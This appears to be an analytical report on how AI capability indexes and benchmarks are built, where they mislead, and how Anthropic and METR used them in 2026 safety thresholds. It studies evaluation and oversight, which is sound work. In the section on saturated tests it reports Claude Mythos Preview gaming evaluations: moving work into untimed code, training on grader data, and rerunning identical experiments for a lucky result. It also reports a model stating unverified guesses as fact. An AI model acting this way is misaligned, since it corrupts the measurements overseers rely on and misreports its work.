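| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VideoMME | Understanding video | −0.35 |

The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, which is why the dimension is called "Claudiness", and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may have changed since. It still shows that a second number can add information relevant to safety, because a model unusually good at operating computers poses different risks from one unusually good at mathematics.

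Some newer indexes report more than one score. Epoch AI publishes separate scores for software engineering and mathematics, and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four abilities for each model and adds results from people. These scores would show that the model in the example is a specialist, though they cover only abilities that somebody has tested.

That limit applies to every method based on differences between models. If all models fail a benchmark, or all pass it, their scores don't vary and the benchmark can't affect a component. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) notes more generally that a dimension of ability stays hidden if no benchmark tests it or if the models in the sample don't differ on it. The first model to gain a new ability might therefore get little or no credit until someone adds a suitable test.

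A strong first component also doesn't show that the tests are broad. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), one component explains 95% of the variation in ten models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks, a higher share than in any of the broader studies. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but the result makes sense because scores on tests from one field should correlate more strongly than scores on tests from many fields.

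How well an index predicts untested abilities depends on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and scores rise together because developers work on many of them at once to meet customer demand. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. In a deep world, a high index would be a reason to suspect dangerous skills that nobody had tested, but in a contingent world, a model might lack such a skill until a developer trained for it, and then gain it with hardly any change in the index.

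Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent view, as are the trade-offs that Hardy and colleagues found. But large models have often gained skills that nobody specifically trained them for, so both views are probably partly right. The best test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If the index predicted the scores on it, that would support the deep view. Such a benchmark is hard to design without knowing what is in the training data.

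### Do equal steps mean equal progress?

An index can rank models correctly but misrepresent how far apart they are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every existing measure of AI capability has this problem. Measuring the speed of progress requires an interval scale, on which each step is the same size. Celsius is an interval scale because going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase in temperature as going from 20 to 30. By contrast, a pupil who gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than one who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call her 50% better.

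The first of the two steps in Lewis's argument goes from the scores to the trait that the index estimates. In the ECI, the S-shaped curve determines the size of the intervals, and Epoch AI chose that curve by convention. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark one year, 73% the next and 88% the year after. With a slope of 1, the curve converts these scores to 0, 1 and 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, which is steady progress. A straight line would show gains of 23 and then 15 percentage points, which is a slowdown. The data barely favour either choice. When Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line that levels off at 0% and 100%, the fit changed only from 0.864 to 0.868, where 1 is perfect.

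The second step is to infer what people care about, such as mathematical or scientific ability, from the estimated trait. Even a perfect scale of the ability to answer benchmark questions might not measure those abilities. Ho and colleagues found a discrepancy of this kind when their index put GPT-5 possibly twice as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-3, though many people had found GPT-5 the less impressive advance. They suggested that intermediate releases had made the later advance less noticeable, or that the data on early models were too sparse. Lewis thinks the intervals on the index never measured impressiveness.

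Measuring ability in units of time doesn't solve the problem. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. It was 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to this time, the 426 minutes gained in one update would be a bigger advance than all earlier progress in AI combined. On the ECI, the same step would be only 6 or 7 points, because the time horizon grew by a factor of 2.45, or about 1.3 doublings, and each doubling corresponded to about 5 points when Epoch AI launched the index. Progress can look exponential on one scale and steady on the other, and the data don't show which is right.

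Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis's argument seems to defeat that claim. But the *FAQ* also says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points, which suggests a better defence. An index doesn't have to measure capability in equal steps, as long as its steps reliably predict something with its own units. The ECI does this to some extent, since Ho and colleagues' index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons. As Lewis points out, early thermometers were also useful before anyone had a theory of temperature, although mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed slightly.

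He also concedes that a different curve would mostly change small gaps between models and leave the overall picture intact. People can judge the rough size of a gap without a scale, such as when they see that a beginner is further from a competent chess player than two grandmasters are from each other. His objection matters less for a threshold set at a certain level, because applying one only requires putting models in the right order.

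The choice of benchmarks matters much more when an index supplies the evidence for a threshold based on acceleration, such as the one in Anthropic's policy. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year on their original scale before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. The slope ratio, the recent rate divided by the earlier one, was about 1.95. Lewis suggests that the tests may have caused part of this increase. Many benchmarks released since 2024 focus on mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of the reasoning models released at about the same time. On average, the slopes of these benchmarks are about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because a real acceleration could produce the same data.

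Random variation can also look like an acceleration. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress at a constant rate, their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and they recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. Before treating a slope ratio of about 2 as evidence that the rate of progress has doubled, a developer could recalculate it with a different curve and with a fixed set of benchmarks. If the ratio fell to 1.5 under an equally plausible curve, the index alone couldn't show whether the threshold had been crossed.

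## When narrow tests mislead about broad capability

An index is only as good as the benchmarks behind it. Checking whether a high score reflects wider ability requires testing the same models on tasks closer to real work. Several teams have done this. In some cases the models did much worse than their scores suggested, and in others they could do things the tests had missed.

### Code that passes the tests

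SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. Automated tests check whether the patch works. A score of 60% means that the model's patches passed the tests for 300 of the 500 problems. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model could resolve 60% of the problems that come up in such projects.

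For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on three of SWE-bench's twelve projects. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch, and they gave a reason for each one they rejected.

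Maintainers can also be too strict or inconsistent, so METR had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a model with a rate of 34% gets a corrected score of 50%. The corrected scores were still on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated test scores. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

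Some of these patches didn't solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Maintainers accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were now only matters of code quality. The automated tests can't detect such problems. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, and a program can check whether code runs much more easily than whether other people can maintain it.

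METR doesn't conclude that the models were unable to write acceptable code. They had one attempt each, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the faults, and the models are now more than a year old. The study is good evidence that a benchmark score can't be read as the share of real problems solved, but it is weak evidence of how large the gap is today.

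### Tests that become targets

Automated tests can also reject good work. Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?*, a newsletter analysis from spring 2026, reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used another name failed. A model that solved every problem except these 82 would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%.

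Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the same spring, scored 93.9%, or about 470 problems. It must therefore have passed more than 50 of the 82 faulty ones. The solutions are on the public web, and Point Estimate suggests that the model had memorised some of them. Anthropic denied that memorisation was the main reason for the model's improvement. A strong model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from a project's conventions, but seems unlikely to do so more than 50 times.

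OpenAI had meanwhile recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, and published the results in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public problems broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

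A score of 80.3% means passing 587 problems, but the engineers counted only 482 without a known fault, so at least 105 of the passes were on problems they considered broken. For about 69 problems, the engineers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so incomplete solutions could pass. That leaves at least 36 passes on problems with other main faults, such as overly strict tests or misleading descriptions, where a model would have needed luck, a good guess or prior knowledge of the answer.

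Developers also train their models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks. METR, in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on with reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). A model can then improve faster on the benchmark than on the work it represents. The rise from 23% to 80% surely includes a lot of real progress, but the scores alone don't show how much. OpenAI uses such results in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework, so a test that rejects correct solutions could make a model appear to be below a threshold it has already reached.

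### The person using the model

Most benchmarks test a model alone, although its effects often depend on the person using it. When METR ran a trial from February to June 2025, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, without any help. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

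The 19% figure is now out of date. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20. The trial missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true speedup was probably larger.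 METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

In medicine, the gap between a model alone and a person using it was even wider. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked them to name a possible cause and decide what to do next, such as seeing a doctor or calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models from 2024, while a control group could use whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

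| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | less than 34.5% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | less than 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group. They often didn't tell the model important details, and when the model did mention the right condition, they didn't always include it in their answer. Scores on medical examination questions did not predict these failures, and neither did tests in which a second language model played the patient. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but testers would need to include real people to find out.

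People can also gain a lot from a model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a study in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times as high for those with a frontier model as for those with only the internet. One possible reason the model helped more here is that a patient has to supply the facts of the case, whereas a model can write most of a laboratory procedure from what it learned in training.

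A threshold for biological weapons concerns this kind of help. In a trial described in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for those with only the internet. That is 2.53 times as high, below the 2.8 times that Anthropic had set as its threshold. Every plan contained critical errors. The trial is much more relevant to the threshold than a score on biology questions, but Anthropic did not repeat it for Claude Opus 4.6, its best model when it wrote the report, so it had to rely on the older model's result.

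### Paid work from start to finish

Tests made from complete paid projects avoid some of these problems. The best known is the *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. It contains 240 projects from 23 areas of freelance work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page, the projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Scale AI says the median project takes a person about 11.5 hours and pays $200.

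An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators then compare it with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. These are the results on the Center's current page, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*:

| Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
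|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The three newest results are from July 2026, and models released since then may do better. The first published figure for Fable 5, reported by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464*, was slightly higher at 16.1%. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the testing, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Even if Fable 5 had failed the other 22 projects, its rate would have been 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

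These rates are far below the same models' scores on ordinary benchmarks. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a varied set of tasks done by typing commands, but only 6.3% on the freelance projects. The two tests differ in subject, length and standard, so the gap has no single cause. One cause is that a client may reject a whole project because of one bad part. Fable 5's engagement ring design was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs holding the stone still looked unprofessional, so the evaluators would not have accepted it as finished work.

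Human evaluation is expensive, so the Center also built an AI judge that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center calibrated the judge on four earlier systems, which human evaluators had given a combined rate of 3.3%. But the judge greatly overrated newer models, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, between two and three times the human figures. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a crude 3D model of a bathroom along with an attractive picture made with an image generator. To notice that the model is crude, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it, which is the kind of work AI agents are still bad at.

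The AI judge did rank the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could therefore use such a judge to decide which of two models is stronger. It would be much riskier to use it for a threshold that depends on an absolute level, such as whether a model can do a professional's work.

Even a very high score on the Remote Labor Index would not show that AI can do whole jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed it and two other tests based on paid work, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect progress on all three to correlate with real usefulness. But the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, while an employee often has to work out what the task is, remember earlier decisions and deal with colleagues.

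### Abilities that isolated tests missed

Narrow tests can also make a model look weaker than it is, especially when a dangerous act takes many steps. The UK AI Security Institute tests hacking skills with puzzles in which a model has to exploit a flaw to find hidden text. The puzzles have four levels of difficulty, and models reached near-perfect scores on the easiest level long ago. But even the expert-level puzzles test single skills, whereas a real attacker may have to break into one computer, steal a password, use it on another computer and continue like this for days.

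The Institute therefore built simulated networks to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, and the full attack has 32 steps that would take an expert more than 10 hours. In the spring 2026 results that Point Estimate collected, Claude Opus 4.6 never completed the attack, but got through 28 steps in the best of its ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three attempts out of ten, and GPT-5.5 in two. No model had yet completed a harder network called Cooling Tower.

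Because failures add up over many steps, a small improvement on single steps can greatly increase a model's chance of completing the whole attack. If one failure ends the attempt, raising reliability per step from 90% to 96% increases the chance of completing all 32 steps from 3% to 27%, while a test of single steps would show a gain of only 6 points.

Counting only completed attacks can also make progress look more sudden than it is. The count rose from zero to three, but Opus 4.6 had already come within four steps of the end. Point Estimate combined several cyber tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was less than a month ahead of the earlier trend. Counting completed steps gives earlier warning than counting completed attacks, and testers can easily report both.

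The simulated network also makes the models look more capable in some ways than they are, because it has no defenders trying to stop the attack and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it had gained access, but the Institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

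How testers set up a model can matter as much as which tasks they choose. A scaffold is software around a model that lets it use tools or split a job into parts. The UK AI Security Institute reports that in late 2024, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on SWE-bench by almost 40% compared with the strongest model in a minimal set-up. For a long time, the newest model in a minimal set-up did worse than the previous generation's best agent with a scaffold. A developer who tested only with the minimal set-up could therefore have underestimated, by more than a generation, what users would soon be able to do. The difference had narrowed by 2025, though the Institute isn't sure why.

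Better tools probably also account for some of the progress on the Remote Labor Index. For the July 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until that agent approved it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. The new models and set-up arrived together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

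### The same model in different domains

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, comes mainly from software tasks. In its 2025 comparison of domains, METR estimated it for other kinds of work, using published results on nine benchmarks. The formula is

P(success) = c + (1 − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of guessing correctly, c, is 0 except on multiple-choice tests. On METR's own tasks, β is about 0.6. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes would then succeed at 77% of 25-minute tasks, 50% of 100-minute tasks and 35% of 200-minute tasks.

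For some benchmarks, METR had results for easy and hard tasks separately and could estimate both h and β. For others it had only one overall score, so it assumed a β of 0.6 and looked for the horizon that would produce that score. The results differed enormously:

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
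| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | not comparable | about 20 months |
| Questions about videos | not meaningful | not meaningful |

If a model's horizon was 100 minutes for software, a horizon 50 times shorter for computer use would be 2 minutes. A factor of 50 is about 5.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, computer use was nearly two years behind. Anyone who knew only the software result would have greatly overestimated how useful these models were as office assistants. Part of the gap may have come from poor tools, because OSWorld, one of the computer-use tests, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Visual perception was also the main source of errors on Humanity's First Exam.

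The figures are rough. Many benchmarks had no timed human attempts, so METR estimated how long the tasks take people. It also had few tests in domains where models are weak, and none that covered the main skills of management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Since the tests mostly cover what AI does well, the real spread across all work is probably even wider.

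In some domains, task length doesn't predict success. Models answered questions about hour-long videos almost as well as questions about short ones, so METR left video out of its main comparison. The Center for AI Safety found the same with freelance projects, where success rates did not fall as the human working time rose. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they could finish in minutes some art and programming jobs that would take a person hours. A single time horizon for all remote work would therefore mean very little.

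Even within software, the horizon describes an average. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

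### From AI research to every kind of research

Safety assessments sometimes use one domain as evidence about all the others. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research in sensitive fields. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic and was therefore far from automating AI research. It treated AI research as an "early proxy" for the other fields and concluded that the risk was very low in all of them.

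Anthropic's automated research tests were no longer much help, because Opus 4.6 had come close to the maximum on one set and slightly exceeded the rule-out score on another. The case therefore depended mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none thought so. They said the model couldn't manage vague, week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities.

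In May 2026, METR published two versions of a review, one of Anthropic's original report and one that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections. In the updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this.

Much of the criticism concerns the survey. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so the result would have looked the same whether all 16 thought the chance was 40% or 1%. Five people first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model. One of the five never gave a direct answer, but the original report counted this person as a no. The survey also opened with a statement that its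 results would be a main input for ruling out a higher risk level, which METR thought might have influenced the answers.

METR's own trial gave it another reason to distrust the survey. Developers in the trial had believed that AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. Staff at an AI company may know the models better, but they were also estimating an effect that nobody had measured.

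The argument has two further gaps. First, AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it. If models wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast. Second, the argument generalises from AI research to every other field. METR thought AI research was probably an early proxy, but it wanted this argued explicitly, ideally with evidence comparing how close models are to automating each field.

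The proxy works only if models can automate AI research before, or at about the same time as, the other dangerous fields. There are good reasons to expect this, since programming is one of the things models do best and developers have a strong incentive to improve it. But results from the UK AI Security Institute show that the order can depend on the test. Models first beat biologists with PhDs on open-ended biology questions in early 2024, only months after the best models had failed more than 95% of hour-long software tasks. In 2025, however, models in the institute's tests still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, from start to finish, although they could find the sequences they needed. Judging biology by the questions alone would therefore put it ahead of software, but comparing complete tasks in both fields might reverse the order.

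METR reached its own view of Opus 4.6 largely from evidence outside the report, including its own tests of the model. According to its summary, METR also considered that nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field since its release. The lack of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that many people have used for months, but it can't help a developer decide whether to release a new model or to use one internally without ever releasing it.

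## General-capability indexes in company safety reports

One case in Anthropic's research threshold depends on how fast AI is improving. Since April 2026, Anthropic has measured that pace partly with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google DeepMind also has an index, and in October it reported that its progress had not sped up significantly.

### Anthropic's version of the index

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, introduced an index called the AECI (Anthropic ECI). Anthropic applied Epoch AI's method to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks were Anthropic's own. Few results connect Epoch AI's data to Anthropic's, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with scores on the public index.

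The index provided evidence about the acceleration case of the research threshold. Under the wording at the time, which was simpler than it is now, this case applied if automated AI research dramatically accelerated AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, but the index would rise in the same way if a company sped up by hiring people or buying computers. Anthropic therefore uses the index to rule out that the threshold has been reached. If capabilities as a whole are improving no faster than before, AI is probably not making them improve dramatically faster. Faster improvement would need further investigation to find its cause.

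The first half of that reasoning has a gap, because AI might contribute a great deal but only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes something like this. Internal use of AI had been a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress, but Anthropic saw no clear signs of dramatic acceleration. So a steady index is evidence against unusually fast progress, but not against a large contribution from AI. That may be acceptable for this threshold, because the danger Anthropic has in mind comes from the speed of progress.

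To look for acceleration, Anthropic plots AECI against time for each of its models that beat all the earlier ones. It picks a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the trend on each side, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

The result depends heavily on the breakpoint. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months, with index scores of 130, 135, 140, 145, 150 and 162. Progress is perfectly steady until the last model, which gains 12 points instead of 5. With simple averages in place of fitted lines, the slope ratios are:

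| Breakpoint | Points per release before it | Points per release after it | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at 150 | 5 | 12 | 2.4 |
| Model at 145 | 5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Model at 140 | 5 | 7.3 | 1.5 |

Anthropic used each of the three models before Mythos Preview as a breakpoint and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Either one large jump at the end of a steady trend or a lasting change of pace could produce a spread like this, and nobody can tell which happened until later models come out.

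Anthropic says that most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them help to place the model precisely, and that the trend line has only a small number of points. It considers the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the slope ratio held. It describes the ratio as relatively stable in these tests, but its conclusion says that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with such changes. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at the time.

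The error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, this produces a spread only half as wide as the true sampling error, because any two refits share most of their data. The index is more complicated than an average, but refitting probably understates its error too. Refitting also can't reveal a bias in the whole collection of benchmarks, such as too many programming tests.

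### Four reasons for discounting the bend

A ratio of 1.86 is close to a doubling, and 4.3 is far above one. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It gave four reasons for thinking AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

The most direct evidence is that people made the advances behind the jump. Anthropic interviewed those involved, who said they had no significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive, though it told external reviewers more. The interviews don't seem biased in an obvious direction. In METR's first trial, developers overestimated how much AI had helped them, and researchers making the same mistake would give AI too much credit. But a researcher who is asked where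 an idea came from might not mention how much of the code for testing it AI had written.

Anthropic also argues that the index measures past progress, while the threshold concerns a model's future effect on research. Mythos Preview can't have sped up its own development, only that of later models. This is true, but it is no reason to believe that the model falls short of the threshold. If AI did cause the bend, a weaker model was already accelerating research, and Mythos Preview would presumably accelerate it more. The argument also weakens the case for using the index to rule out that a model has reached the threshold, because a flat trend up to a new model's release would reveal just as little about how that model will affect research.

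The third reason is that higher productivity doesn't translate directly into faster progress. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI (this is the geometric mean of widely varying answers). But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and Anthropic estimated that overall progress had sped up by a factor of less than 2. To reach 2 in this way, it would need a productivity gain about ten times as large. Suppose the relation is a simple power law:

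progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^ε

If doubling progress takes a 40-fold productivity gain, then ε is ln 2 ÷ ln 40, or about 0.19, and a 4-fold gain speeds up progress by a factor of only 4^0.19, or about 1.3. With an ε of 0.5, the same 4-fold gain would double progress and meet the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion has a comfortable margin if its estimate of how productivity affects progress is roughly right, but it didn't publish that estimate in the system card.

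The survey figure is probably too high. METR suspected, in comments that Anthropic published in September, that staff had overestimated their productivity gain, which would strengthen Anthropic's case. Measures of output are no better a guide to progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, but a company can merge far more code without training better models any sooner. Still, the margin seems to have shrunk quickly. METR's figure from the August risk report was 1.97, although it may not measure quite the same thing.

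In the first weeks of internal use, several people reported that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up each claim and found a real contribution, but one that was smaller than it first seemed or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias, since nobody looked for contributions that had gone unnoticed. Moreover, the threshold concerns the pace of research, and a model with no ideas of its own might still raise the pace a lot by carrying out other people's ideas quickly and reliably.

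The main evidence that AI did not cause the bend is the interviews and the productivity estimate, and outsiders cannot fully check either. They make the claim plausible, but the published evidence does not support a much stronger conclusion.

### Saturated tests and the judgement that replaced them

If a model failed Anthropic's automated research tasks, that was meant to show it had not reached the threshold. The tasks helped little with Opus 4.6 and even less with Mythos Preview. The scores below come from the Mythos Preview card and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026). The last column shows the score Anthropic considers equivalent to 40 hours of human work.

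| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | 40-hour level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a piece of low-level code run faster | 190× | 399× | 431× | 300× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.8 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 5.3 |
| Building a compiler, complex tests passed | 65.8% | 77.2% | 85.3% | 90% |

Only the compiler task could still show a shortfall, and Mythos 5 was less than 5 points from the limit. In September, Anthropic did not run the set for Mythos 5.1.

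The high scores also needed checking. Mythos Preview cheated in two new ways. In a task that measured how fast it could make a small model train, it moved the work into an untimed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the data the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these runs. It later discovered that scores on the training task had also depended on which processor each run was given. When Anthropic repeated the test on fixed hardware, Mythos Preview's speedup rose from 42 to 61 times.

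Because the tests were saturated, Anthropic based its decision mainly on what staff saw when they used the model. Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially senior ones. In one example, after it had finished speeding up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most on identical code, trying to get a lucky measurement. Anthropic also examined 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 and found that the model had stated an unverified guess as fact in 41 of them.

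Anthropic also surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but this time it did not discuss it with them. That was probably wise, since METR had doubts about the survey in the February risk report, for which Anthropic had contacted people who gave high answers.

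None of this evidence comes from the index. Staff observations help show whether a model could replace researchers, which is the other case in the threshold, while the index is relevant only to the pace of progress. Anthropic connects the two by arguing that a dramatic acceleration would probably require either a model broad enough to replace many senior researchers or an extreme specialised ability, which staff would notice. This argument is about breadth, but Anthropic supports it with judgement rather than a measurement of breadth.

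### One jump or a new pace?

Later system cards, including the one for Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, continued to report the index. These are the published estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | June 2026 card | September 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 158.9 (156.2 to 162.8) | |
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4) | 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5) |
| Opus 5 | | 160.7 (157.4 to 167.1) |
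| Mythos 5.1 | | 162.0 (158.2 to 169.0) |

Anthropic argued in June that these results don't fit a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. In such a loop, Mythos 5 should have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was. It was above the trend by about the same amount, as if the line had shifted upwards once and then continued at its old slope. In September, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1.

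The estimates support this reading, but their margins of error are large compared with the gains expected in so short a time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, has a fixed score of 130, so Anthropic's best models had gained about 1.2 points a month by September 2026. For Mythos 5, released two months after Mythos Preview, the average rate predicts a score of about 161.4, almost exactly its actual score, but double that rate predicts about 164, which is also within the interval. For Mythos 5.1, nearly three months later, the doubled rate predicts about 166 on the September scale, again within the interval. Two consecutive estimates on the trend are better evidence than one, but the index couldn't have ruled out a doubling that began in the spring.

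The problem seems to be getting worse. The upper limit for Mythos 5 in June was 4 points above the estimate, while for Mythos 5.1 it was 7 points above, or nearly six months of progress at the average rate. A likely cause is that most benchmarks are too easy for these models, so they can show that a model is at least as good as the previous one but give little indication of how much better it might be. METR had the same difficulty when it gave Mythos 5 some of its hardest software tasks. The results were consistent with roughly normal progress, but METR reported that the tasks could not establish an upper bound on the model's abilities.

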